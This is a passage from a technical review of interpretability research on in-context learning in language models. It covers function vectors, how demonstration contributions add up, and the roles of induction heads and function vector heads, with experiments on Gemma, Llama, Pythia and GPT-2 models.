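Σ_b ‖v⁽ᵇ⁾ − Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾‖² + λ‖w‖²

Here b indexes the prompts and λ sets the strength of the penalty. All prompts in the batch share the same weights, one per position.

Some additivity is built into attention, since a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. But a head's attention weights can vary from prompt to prompt, and different heads can weight the same prompt differently. The fit tests whether one fixed weight per position can replace these varying weights.

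In Gemma 2 2B, the mean cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925, and the mean R², which measures how much of the actual vector's variation the fit explains, was at least 0.875. As a control, the researchers fitted each prompt's vector with sub-vectors from other prompts for the same task. The cosine was often still 0.80 to 0.85 and R² 0.70 to 0.80, so much of the fit comes from what all prompts for a task have in common, and the prompt's own demonstrations account for the rest. In a second control, they scrambled the coordinates of the sub-vectors, and the fit fell to nearly zero.

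The researchers also injected the fitted sum into zero-shot prompts. With three or five demonstrations, it recovered most of the actual vector's accuracy. In a smaller check with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, it recovered 82% to 112% of that accuracy, although R² fell as low as 0.69. The researchers scored each vector at its best layer and scale, so a fitted vector with the right direction but the wrong length would still do well.

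The demonstrations may depend on one another even though their contributions add up. The mask limits only what the last token can read, so the sub-vector for the third demonstration may already include information from the first two. To remove that information, the researchers also ran the model with all attention blocked between different demonstrations and between the demonstrations and the query word, while the last token could still read everything. A weighted sum fitted well in this condition too.

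### An example with invented weights

Suppose a vector has two coordinates. The first pushes the model towards the past tense, and the second pushes it towards copying. Suppose also that the prompt contains three demonstrations, two of them ambiguous, and that the query is "swim".

| Demonstration | Sub-vector | Weights that favour later positions | Weights that favour the informative pair |
|---|---|---|---|
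| put: put | (1, 3) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| make: made | (4, 0) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| let: let | (1, 3) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | (1.9, 2.1) | (3.4, 0.6) |

The first set of weights gives 0.2 × (1, 3) + 0.3 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 3) = (1.9, 2.1). This leans slightly towards copying, so the model would probably repeat "swim". The second set gives (3.4, 0.6), which points clearly towards "swam". If the vector from the unmasked prompt were (3.2, 0.8), its cosine similarity with the second sum would be about 0.998. The same sub-vectors can therefore add up to vectors for different tasks, depending on their weights.

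The weights that the researchers fitted in Gemma 2 2B show a similar contrast. They used five demonstrations, and in the ambiguous prompts the second and fourth were informative:

| Task | Weights without contextualization | Weights with contextualization |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.16, 0.20, 0.21, 0.25, 0.31 | 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19, 0.18 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | 0.10, 0.21, 0.16, 0.32, 0.35 | 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50, −0.01 |

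In the ambiguous task, contextualization raises the combined weight of the informative demonstrations from 0.52 to 0.89. The last demonstration has the largest weight without contextualization and almost none with it. Fitting one weight per position can reveal this shift only because the informative demonstrations are in the same positions in every prompt of the batch.

### Attention to the informative demonstrations

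The researchers built five ambiguous tasks. One used past tenses, and the others used English-French pairs such as "menu: menu", Chinese characters that are the same in simplified and traditional script, English-Japanese pairs whose answers are also valid Chinese, and words such as "Jupiter" that already have a capital letter. They mixed ambiguous and informative demonstrations in a ratio of about two to one, or seven to three in prompts with ten demonstrations. They tested each mixture in two arrangements to separate the effect of content from that of position.

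On ordinary tasks without contextualization, the function vector heads mostly attend more to later demonstrations. On ambiguous tasks they also tend to favour the informative demonstrations, and contextualization strengthens this preference. In past-tense prompts, three of the ten demonstrations were informative. Without contextualization, these three received 32% of the attention that went to demonstrations, and with it they received 61%. An even split would give them 30%, so nearly all of the preference on this task comes from contextualization.

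To test the role of the keys, the researchers kept the last token's query vector fixed, ran Gemma 2 2B without contextualization, and gave the ambiguous demonstrations keys from informative ones in other prompts. The preference for informative demonstrations disappeared, leaving a pattern that depended mainly on position. Giving the informative demonstrations keys from ambiguous ones had a similar effect. The keys must therefore carry information about whether a demonstration identifies the task.

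In Bakalova and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, swapping keys between valid prompts barely changed accuracy on the five ordinary tasks. With ten demonstrations of capital cities, for example, accuracy went from 80% to 81%. The results are compatible, because exchanging one clear demonstration for another leaves the heads with equally informative keys. But the swapping result is evidence against the idea that, on these tasks, the heads must pick out demonstrations whose inputs resemble the query.

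### Where heads look and what they read

Contextualization could improve a function vector by changing which tokens the heads attend to (queries and keys) or what information they take from those tokens (values). To separate these effects, the researchers took the queries and keys from a run with or without contextualization, and independently did the same for the values. For each of the four combinations, they extracted a function vector and measured its best injection accuracy, F(QK, V), where QK and V are each 1 with contextualization and 0 without.

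The effect of queries and keys is the average of their effects under the two value conditions:

φ_QK = ½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

They define φ_V the same way for the values, and the two effects add up to the total gain, F(1,1) − F(0,0). For example, if the accuracies were hypothetically 40% for F(0,0), 60% for F(1,0), 45% for F(0,1) and 70% for F(1,1), then φ_QK would be (20 + 25)/2 = 22.5 points and φ_V would be (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5 points, which add up to the gain of 30 points.

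The researchers ran this experiment on three Gemma 2 models and three Llama 3 models, with three, five and ten demonstrations. They counted an effect as active if it raised accuracy by at least 5 points:

| Active effect | Ambiguous tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys only | 93 | 25 |
| Values only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |
| Total configurations | 180 | 90 |

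On ambiguous tasks, the queries and keys had an active effect in 146 of 180 configurations, and the values had one in 56. Contextualization therefore helps mainly by directing attention to better demonstrations. On ordinary tasks, neither effect reached the threshold in just over half of the configurations, probably because there is less to gain from preferring one clear demonstration over another. The "neither" row also includes cases in which contextualization made the vector worse.

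### What additivity leaves unexplained

The weighted sum describes how the sub-vectors combine but does not explain their weights. Without contextualization, later demonstrations usually count more, and contextualization reduces this bias. With ten demonstrations of capital cities, contextualization moved the average position of the attention from 5.98 to 5.44 (an even split would give 5.5). But with five demonstrations, the second had the largest fitted weight on several ordinary tasks. For capital cities, its weight rose from 0.20 to 0.36, while the average position of the attention moved only from 3.28 to 3.08. The fitted weights therefore reflect more than a general shift towards earlier positions, and the additive formula does not predict that the second demonstration should count most.

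The last token's query vector also depends on different parts of the prompt in different tasks. The researchers computed this vector from prompts with either unrelated demonstrations or a different query word, then patched it into the original prompt. On most ambiguous tasks, using unrelated demonstrations was more disruptive, because the heads no longer attended more to the informative demonstrations in the original prompt. In the capitalisation task, changing the query word was more disruptive. Among ordinary tasks, the capital-city task depended more on the query word and the past-tense task more on the demonstrations.

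The effect of the values is the least consistent. On ambiguous tasks, it was active in 22 of 30 configurations in Gemma 2 9B, but in only 3 of 30 in Gemma 2 27B and 1 of 30 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Contextualized values reduced injection accuracy in some cases, although on ambiguous tasks they generally moved the average function vector closer to the one from prompts with only informative demonstrations. Moving closer to that vector therefore does not necessarily improve injection accuracy.

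Such a sum fits the conjecture that a task vector acts as one combined demonstration. It could also help explain why vectors from longer prompts often transfer better, since adding more sub-vectors averages out some of their individual differences. But the evidence covers only how the vector forms, and later layers may still combine it with the query non-linearly.

### A state that builds up through the layers

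Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, propose a theory in which the function vector is a compressed state that guides what the model reads next. In their simplified transformer, each layer takes a small set of numbers from every demonstration zᵢ and averages them over the N demonstrations:

φₗ = (1/N) Σᵢ λₗ(zᵢ, Φₗ₋₁)

The state Φₗ₋₁ holds the averages from all earlier layers, and the model appends φₗ to it. The function λₗ determines which numbers to extract. Because λₗ depends on the state, the model can first roughly identify the task, then extract details that matter only for tasks of that kind. In the theory, MLPs determine what to extract and attention averages it.

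Raj and Reddy tested this on linear regression. In one version, the possible hidden rules form a tree, and each rule is a path of left and right turns from the root. A model with several layers can find the first turn and then look only at the relevant branch, while what a one-layer model extracts has to be fixed in advance. With the same total number of extracted values, deep models had lower errors than one-layer models, though not as low as those of the theory's adaptive strategy. When the rules instead followed a Gaussian distribution, depth gave no advantage, because the values extracted early do not change which values are worth extracting next.

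They also took the keys from a run with one rule and used them to replace the keys in a run with another, from a chosen layer onwards. Errors rose sharply when the two rules' paths split near the root of the tree and the replacement started early. The replacement had little or no effect when the rules were close together in the tree or when it started late. In these small models, the partial state therefore controls what later layers extract.

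Within a single layer, Raj and Reddy's vector is also a sum over demonstrations. But across layers, what the model extracts from one demonstration depends on the state it has built up from all of them. A sub-vector extracted from one demonstration alone could lack information that the model would extract only after processing the others. The close fit in Gemma 2 suggests that this refinement at the last token contributes little to the function vector in simple word tasks. It may matter more when the rules have several levels, as in Raj and Reddy's tree.

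The theory also leaves out the softmax and gives every demonstration equal weight, so it cannot explain the shift towards informative demonstrations. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* includes a different theoretical model, with one layer, softmax attention and two possible tasks. The best solution for this model gives ambiguous demonstrations no attention when an informative one is present. In Gemma 2 2B the shift is only partial, and ambiguous demonstrations still received 39% of the attention in the past-tense prompts.

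## Function vector heads and induction heads

Before researchers described function vectors, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. Induction heads copy a token from the prompt, whereas function vector heads help represent a task. Researchers therefore later investigated which kind of head a model depends on when it learns from demonstrations, and whether one kind develops from the other.

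### How an induction circuit copies

Suppose a text contains the name "Niels Bohr" and, some sentences later, "Niels" again, with each word a single token. A model can predict that "Bohr" comes next using two attention heads in different layers.

At the first "Bohr", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds to that position's residual stream the information that the preceding word was "Niels". When the model reaches the second "Niels", an induction head in a later layer forms a query vector that matches keys containing "preceded by Niels", so it attends to the first "Bohr". Its value and output matrices then copy that token's identity and raise the logit for "Bohr".

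The second head depends on the first because a key comes only from the residual stream at its own position. Without the previous-token head, nothing in the key at "Bohr" would match "Niels".

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found this connection in GPT-2 small from the weights alone. The measure compares what an earlier head writes with what a later head reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

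Here W is the matrix that determines the earlier head's output, R is the matrix the later head uses to compare queries and keys, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. C is high when the later head is sensitive to the directions the earlier head writes in. For all five induction heads in GPT-2 small, the same previous-token head has the highest C of any earlier head.

Wang also tested how much of the copying depends on these heads. The prompts contained 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens, and Wang measured copying by how much the model's loss dropped on the second block. Freezing the five most obvious induction heads at their average outputs removed 60.8% of this drop, so a substantial part of the copying survived without them. Freezing a group of 30 heads that the weights link together, including those five, removed 94.7%, whereas random groups of matching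 size and layers removed a median of 1.9%.

Researchers use similar prompts to find induction heads. They give the model s random tokens, repeat the sequence, and average the attention that each token in the second copy pays to the token after its first occurrence:

score = (1/(s − 1)) · Σᵢ A(s + i → i + 1)

where A(s + i → i + 1) is the head's attention weight from position s + i to position i + 1, and i runs from 1 to s − 1. For example, take the sequence "cat, door, blue, cat, door". If a head at the second "cat" puts 0.9 of its attention on the first "door", and at the second "door" puts 0.7 on "blue", its score is 0.8. The tokens are random so that grammar and familiar phrases can't guide the attention. The score measures only where a head attends, not whether it makes the attended token more likely.

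### The evidence for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied how induction heads develop in attention-only models with one to three layers. The heads appeared within a short period of training, during which the models' use of context improved. Removing the heads reduced that use.

Later ablations seemed to extend the result to few-shot learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, cite a study by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova in which removing a small share of the top induction heads reduced the gains from demonstrations by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

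Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions improve over the course of a text, not its accuracy on a task with demonstrations. The ablation studies did not test whether the induction heads they removed were also function vector heads.

### Two kinds of head in 12 models

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt, addresses both problems. They compared function vector heads and induction heads in seven Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models (117 million to 1.6 billion) and Llama 2 7B. They computed each head's induction score on 1,000 sequences, each consisting of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again, and used the AIE as its function vector score. In each model, they selected the top 2% of heads by each score.

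The two sets share no heads in seven of the models, and 5% to 15% of their heads in the other five. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two kinds of head are mostly distinct. Zero overlap is weak evidence for this in the smallest models, though. Four models have between 48 and 144 heads, so their top 2% is at most three heads, and even one shared head would make the overlap a third or more.

Yet heads of each kind score high on the other kind's measure. In most models, function vector heads are around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads rank similarly by AIE. So in a model with 1,024 heads, a function vector head would typically rank between about 50th and 100th by induction score, above most heads but outside the top 20.

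Function vector heads are also, on average, slightly deeper in the models than induction heads. This may be because they perform a more abstract computation, but Yin and Steinhardt call this interpretation speculative.

Neither score explains the differences between smaller and larger models. Induction scores are similar across the 12 models, and AIE values show no clear trend with size. AIE values are especially low in Pythia 70M and Llama 2, and high in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, which have unusually wide heads for their size. Adding a function vector to shuffled-label prompts restored most of the lost accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B, which has narrower heads than other models of similar size. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that wide heads might favour function vectors, but 12 models from three families are too few to test this.

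### Removing one kind while keeping the other

The overlap in scores makes a simple ablation misleading. Suppose head P ranks first by induction score and also has a high AIE, while heads Q and R only copy. Removing P and Q, the top two by induction score, lowers accuracy by 20 points, but removing Q and R while keeping P lowers it by only 1 point. Nearly all the damage in the first ablation came from removing P, perhaps because of what it contributes to the function vector, so that result is weak evidence that the model needs induction.

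Yin and Steinhardt therefore used ablation with exclusion. They skipped heads in the top 2% by AIE when removing induction heads, and heads in the top 2% by induction score when removing function vector heads. They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They ranked the heads by AIE on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten demonstrations per prompt and 100 prompts per task.

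When the two sets of heads were allowed to overlap, removing function vector heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads, and removing either hurt it more than removing random heads. The gap between function vector heads and induction heads narrowed as more heads were removed, partly because the two sets increasingly contained the same heads.

With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still caused a large drop, and the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grew with model size. In Pythia 70M, the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros or with another head's output gave similar results.

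Function vector heads have an advantage in this comparison because the AIE already measures an effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score is based on attention to random tokens. The AIE should therefore predict few-shot accuracy better. Ranking and testing the heads on separate tasks rules out heads that matter only for the tasks used to select them, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

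Excluding the shared heads also leaves open why they matter. Ablation removes a head's whole output, so it cannot separate the effect of the head's copying from that of its contribution to the function vector. The results do show that large models can lose many heads with a clear induction pattern and still learn from demonstrations, as long as they keep their top function vector heads.

### Two measures of in-context learning

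Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations with the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, which they call the token-loss difference:

D = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the model's average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens, here over 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text. A larger D means the model gains more from a longer context.

In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced D more than removing function vector heads did, the reverse of the few-shot result. The gap narrowed in the largest models. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure.

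D is a difference, so it doesn't register damage that is equal at both positions. These invented losses show how it can miss a large effect:

| Heads removed | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Function vector heads | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads | 3.05 | 2.85 | 0.20 |

Removing the function vector heads does more damage at both positions but leaves D unchanged.

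Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, observed much the same pattern in models with about 3 billion parameters. When they removed 9% of the heads, the damage from losing function vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing with position. In their standard model, function vector heads remained more important than induction heads throughout the 4,096-token context. Function vector heads therefore also help predict ordinary text, even though D captures little of that contribution.

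Induction heads help more at later positions because there is more earlier text to copy from. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that 31.7% of token positions in their training data completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same context window. When they computed D only from tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement early in training disappeared. The jump in D that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore mainly marks the start of copying and is poor evidence of when models learn to infer a task.

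### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or declined slightly. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training.

Many function vector heads started as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were comparable to those of heads that specialised in induction, but fell as their AIE rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

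One hypothesis is that models first learn induction heads, which do simple copying, and some of these then develop into function vector heads, which work better for learning tasks from examples. Few-shot accuracy fits this sequence, since it begins to rise when induction heads appear and keeps rising as function vector heads strengthen. The first gains in accuracy come long before step 16,000, so strong function vector heads cannot explain them.

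Yin and Steinhardt also consider whether function vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention becomes more varied, even though it still copies. But function vector heads with low induction scores should then matter less, and removing them in the ablations with exclusion did a lot of damage.

The stepping-stone account is also incomplete, because some function vector heads never had a high induction score. The evidence for it is observational, so a head might become an induction head first and a function vector head later because both roles suit its layer or its starting weights, without the first role helping it learn the second. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop. The closest experiments so far have changed the training signal for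 copying.

### Training a model to copy less

Şahin and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters using a method they call Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model still reads every token, but some tokens do not count towards the loss. These are the positions

M = {j : (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some i < j}

where xⱼ is the token at position j. If "Niels Bohr" occurs twice, the model gets no training signal for predicting the second "Bohr" from the second "Niels". A stricter version also leaves out pairs of similar tokens, which raises the masked share of the data from 31.7% to 52.5%.

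Hapax withholds practice at copying and also discourages it. At the positions that still count toward the loss, the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token is always the wrong answer, so training penalizes the model for copying it.

The method worked as intended. After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model correctly completed 93.7% of repeated random sequences, while the Hapax model completed only 13.3%. A third model, which ignored the same number of randomly chosen positions, reached 93.5%, so the smaller training signal did not cause the Hapax model's low accuracy. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training. In the Hapax model only one did, and its score rose gradually instead of suddenly.

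A head can have a high induction score without copying. Of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in the Hapax model, six made the token they attended to less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. A model can also copy without the usual induction pattern. When Şahin and colleagues had earlier tried to suppress copying by penalising that pattern directly, the model learned to copy by reading from a neighbouring position.

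The models mostly retained their few-shot learning ability. The table shows accuracy with five demonstrations on 34 tasks whose answers are not simply copied from the query. In the last two columns, the correct answer never appears in the demonstrations either.

| Tasks | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
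| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

When the answer can appear in the demonstrations, the two models have about the same average score, but they differ widely on some tasks. On sentiment classification, the ordinary model scores 64.6% and the Hapax model 17.4%. The ordinary model's score falls to 2.7% when the answer is excluded from the demonstrations, so it must rely heavily on repeating a label it has seen.

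Excluding the answer from the demonstrations also gives the Hapax model an advantage. On a task with two labels, a model that avoids repeating the demonstrated label can find the answer by elimination, and the Hapax model's score rises to 36.8%. The comparison is fairer on tasks where nearly every query has its own answer, and the Hapax model does better on three of these: past tense (78.2% against 55.3%), plurals (76.6% against 63.9%) and capital cities (42.3% against 29.6%).

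Accuracy fell most on tasks that require picking an item from the prompt. The ordinary model named the first of three listed items 94.9% of the time, compared with 19.1% for the Hapax model. A model that cannot copy from its prompt therefore does poorly on a large class of tasks, even if it can still infer relations such as singular to plural.

Function vector heads still formed in the Hapax model, and removing them reduced accuracy more than removing the heads with the highest induction scores. The two models also began to improve at similar times when the answer was excluded. These results are strong evidence that function vector heads can develop without a sudden rise in induction first. A weaker version of the stepping-stone account remains possible, because the Hapax model kept some heads that match repeated tokens, and those may have been enough for function vector heads to develop.

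The experiment also covers only the beginning of the process. Şahin and colleagues used the Pythia training settings but stopped after 19,900 steps, soon after the point where Yin and Steinhardt saw function vector heads appear. Accuracy was low on many tasks. On antonyms, for example, the ordinary model scored 0.7% and the Hapax model 2.2%. The main comparison uses one training run per method, although two further pairs of runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

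Induction heads and function vector heads may both use the output of previous-token heads, since a model needs to connect "cold" with the "hot" before it whether it is copying the pair or inferring the relation. Removing the top two previous-token heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to nearly zero, while the Hapax models lost less accuracy.

Another experiment by Şahin and colleagues suggests that starting weights also influence which heads become induction heads. They took the output of a layer with a strong previous-token head from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model before training. The highest induction score among the untrained heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three highest-scoring heads were also among the top five at the end of training. Some heads therefore seem to have a slight tendency towards induction from the start,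 which could explain some of the patterns Yin and Steinhardt observed in individual heads.

### Training a model to copy more

If induction were the step that limits few-shot learning, extra training on copying should help. Sabry and Belz tested this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They added snippets to the training text, each consisting of 20 random tokens followed by an exact repetition. At first, a snippet preceded half of the natural examples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Other models were trained on snippets that repeated the 20 tokens in reverse order, or on a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size were trained with the same amount of compute.

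The snippets brought little benefit. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best model trained with snippets scored within 0.3 points of the ordinary model at every size. On 19 tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the two performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but the ordinary model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters. The snippets also made the models worse at predicting natural text, though the difference shrank as the models got larger.

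At the two smaller sizes, the snippets moved induction heads to earlier layers. But at 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model had the higher early induction peaks, so the poorer few-shot results of the model trained with snippets do not show the effect of stronger induction. The snippets also replaced natural text, which could have reduced accuracy for unrelated reasons. Since induction heads appear early in ordinary training, function vector heads may be delayed by something other than a lack of practice at copying. Sabry and Belz's head scores measure copying, so they cannot show whether the snippets affected function vector heads.

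Sabry and Belz also removed the induction heads with the highest scores from each layer. With 12 to 24 heads per layer, their cutoff of 2% amounts to one head in each. The table shows the relative change in average accuracy on the 19 tasks:

| Model | Ordinary: induction heads removed | Ordinary: random heads removed | Copying snippets: induction heads removed | Copying snippets: random heads removed |
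|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The ordinary models lost more accuracy than those trained with snippets. Sabry and Belz infer that training with snippets creates redundant induction heads, so the model depends less on any one of them. The gain of 17.0% from removing random heads in the smallest model suggests that the figures are noisy, at least at that size.

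These losses do not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads hardly matter in models above 1 billion parameters. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function vector heads from the ablation, and copying helps in several of their tasks, such as choosing an item from a list. In Yin and Steinhardt's experiments, too, removing induction heads without this exclusion did more damage than removing random heads.

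### Grown and looped models

The balance between the two kinds of head also depends on how a model gets its layers. Kapl and colleagues compared three models with 36 layers' worth of computation, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The standard model had 36 separate layers from the start. The grown model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle four during training until it had 36, with each copy then training independently. The looped model had 28 separate layers but ran eight of them twice.

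Duplication spread induction heads through the grown model. Its 12 strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from four heads in the original four layers. Ten of the 12 came from two of those heads, which already had high induction scores before the first duplication. Function vector heads again appeared later than induction heads, and six of the 12 strongest function vector heads came from two ancestors.

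The researchers then removed each kind of head with exclusion, following Yin and Steinhardt's method. In all three models, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. The main 2025 results therefore hold in models with quite different training histories.

However, when the researchers removed a larger share of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. So induction heads can contribute to few-shot learning even when the top function vector heads remain in place. The grown model was also about 7 percentage points more accurate than the standard model on grade-school math problems with eight demonstrations, but no experiment links that gain to its induction heads. Kapl and colleagues trained each model only once, so some differences between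 the models could be due to chance.

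## One task in several formats and languages

Most of the vectors described so far come from open-ended English prompts that list word pairs. But a user can also ask for an antonym with a written instruction, as a multiple-choice question or in French, and some models accept pictures as well as text. If a function vector represents the relation itself, all of these prompts should produce much the same vector. Todd and colleagues tested other templates, but those differed mainly in their labels and punctuation, so the results provide little evidence about this.

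### Function vectors from written instructions

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AIE search to prompts that contain an instruction and a query but no demonstrations, such as "Map a country to its capital city" followed by "Egypt". The researchers used Llama 3.1 405B to write instructions from examples of each task, and for each model they kept the five that gave the highest accuracy. They then averaged each head's output at the last token over 100 prompts, 20 for each instruction.

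Because an instruction has no labels to shuffle, Davidson and colleagues made the spoiled prompts by replacing it with another text of similar length and probability: a string of tokens sampled from the model, a fragment of Wikipedia, or an instruction for a different task. For example, they replaced "Create an opposing term" with the Wikipedia fragment "In normal gas exchange" and with the instruction "Change to past state". The sampled strings and fragments remove any sign of a task, while the other instructions remove only the information about which task it is. All three kinds of replacement selected similar heads, so the researchers averaged the scores.

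The instruction vector is the sum of the top 20 heads' averages. Across 50 tasks, injecting it about a third of the way up the model raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models without an injected vector, and how many of their top 20 heads for instructions are also in the top 20 for demonstrations.

| Model | Query alone | With an instruction | With ten demonstrations | Heads shared |
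|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.3% | 71.1% | 75.3% | 7 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 10.7% | 83.3% | 79.0% | 7 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8% | 76.7% | 82.1% | 4 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7.7% | 85.1% | 84.6% | 4 of 20 |

The vector therefore recovers much, but not all, of the instruction's effect. It worked less well in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, partly because the chosen layer, 11 of 32, suited that model poorly. Demonstration vectors scored higher than instruction vectors, but Davidson and colleagues evaluated them on a different test, which used shuffled-label prompts. Each kind of vector scored lower on the other's test, and the drop was larger for instruction vectors.

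Instruction vectors generally worked better in post-trained models than in base models. In OLMo 2 7B, whose developers published the model after each stage of post-training, instruction vectors improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, but hardly changed after the final reinforcement learning stage. Demonstration vectors already worked in the base model. In three base models, injecting the instruction vector from the post-trained version raised accuracy substantially, so those models can use a signal they do not produce well themselves.

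An overlap of four to seven heads is small but larger than chance, since two random sets of 20 heads would share fewer than one on average in models of this size. The top 20 heads for demonstrations had average effects 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those of the top 20 for instructions. Davidson and colleagues infer that instructions engage more heads, each with a smaller role. But the comparison is rough, because the two searches use different spoiled prompts, which leave different amounts of accuracy to recover.

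The researchers also built mixed vectors, selecting heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs on the other. These vectors all did worse than the ordinary ones, but the drop was usually smaller for instruction heads on demonstration prompts than for the reverse. Davidson and colleagues conclude that instruction heads play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. Their figures support this only in absolute terms. Relative to the best heads for each kind of prompt, demonstration heads carry over better, with 28% to 50% of the instruction heads' average effect on instruction prompts. Instruction heads had 16% to 25% of the demonstration heads' average effect on demonstration prompts.

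Adding both vectors at the same layer gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in all four models except the base Llama 3.1 8B. The two vectors may contain complementary information, or the larger intervention may simply have a stronger effect. As a control, the researchers added one vector twice. In some models and tests this worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain comes from the size of the intervention.

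### Heads whose output names the task

A different way of selecting heads gives a much larger overlap between instructions and demonstrations. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, decoded the outputs of individual heads with the logit lens and looked for words that describe the task. On antonym prompts, for example, the output of one head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct decodes to "opposite" and "reverse". They call a head a lexical task head if, on at least 10% of the prompts for a task, one of its top ten decoded tokens is on a list of words for that task.

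On average over 17 tasks, 73% of lexical task heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. In the same model, Davidson and colleagues found that only 4 of the top 20 heads by AIE were shared. The results are compatible because Yang and colleagues looked for a different kind of head, which they describe as separate from the heads behind function vectors. Their criterion also makes overlap more likely, since a head has to express the same few words in both styles, and has to do so in only one prompt out of ten.

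Yang and colleagues also tested whether the heads have the same function in both styles. They averaged the heads' outputs on instruction prompts or on demonstration prompts, scaled them up, and patched them into bare queries such as "Japan:". Outputs from either prompt style raised accuracy by similar amounts, whereas outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of task performance. These heads can carry a signal common to both styles, but because their outputs had to be scaled up, it is unclear how much they contribute in an ordinary run.

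### Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied the question format while keeping demonstrations in every prompt. They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tense, plurals, a word's category, and cause and effect. Each relation appeared in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple-choice English. A multiple-choice demonstration might ask for the antonym of "unveil", list four options and give the letter of the correct one, "conceal". The dataset had 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

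They selected heads by AIE averaged over all the formats, then summed those heads' outputs on each prompt. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors within the same question type had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90. The vectors therefore grouped by format much more than by relation. The same grouping appeared when the answer to the multiple-choice prompts was the word instead of the letter, so the form of the answer does not explain it.

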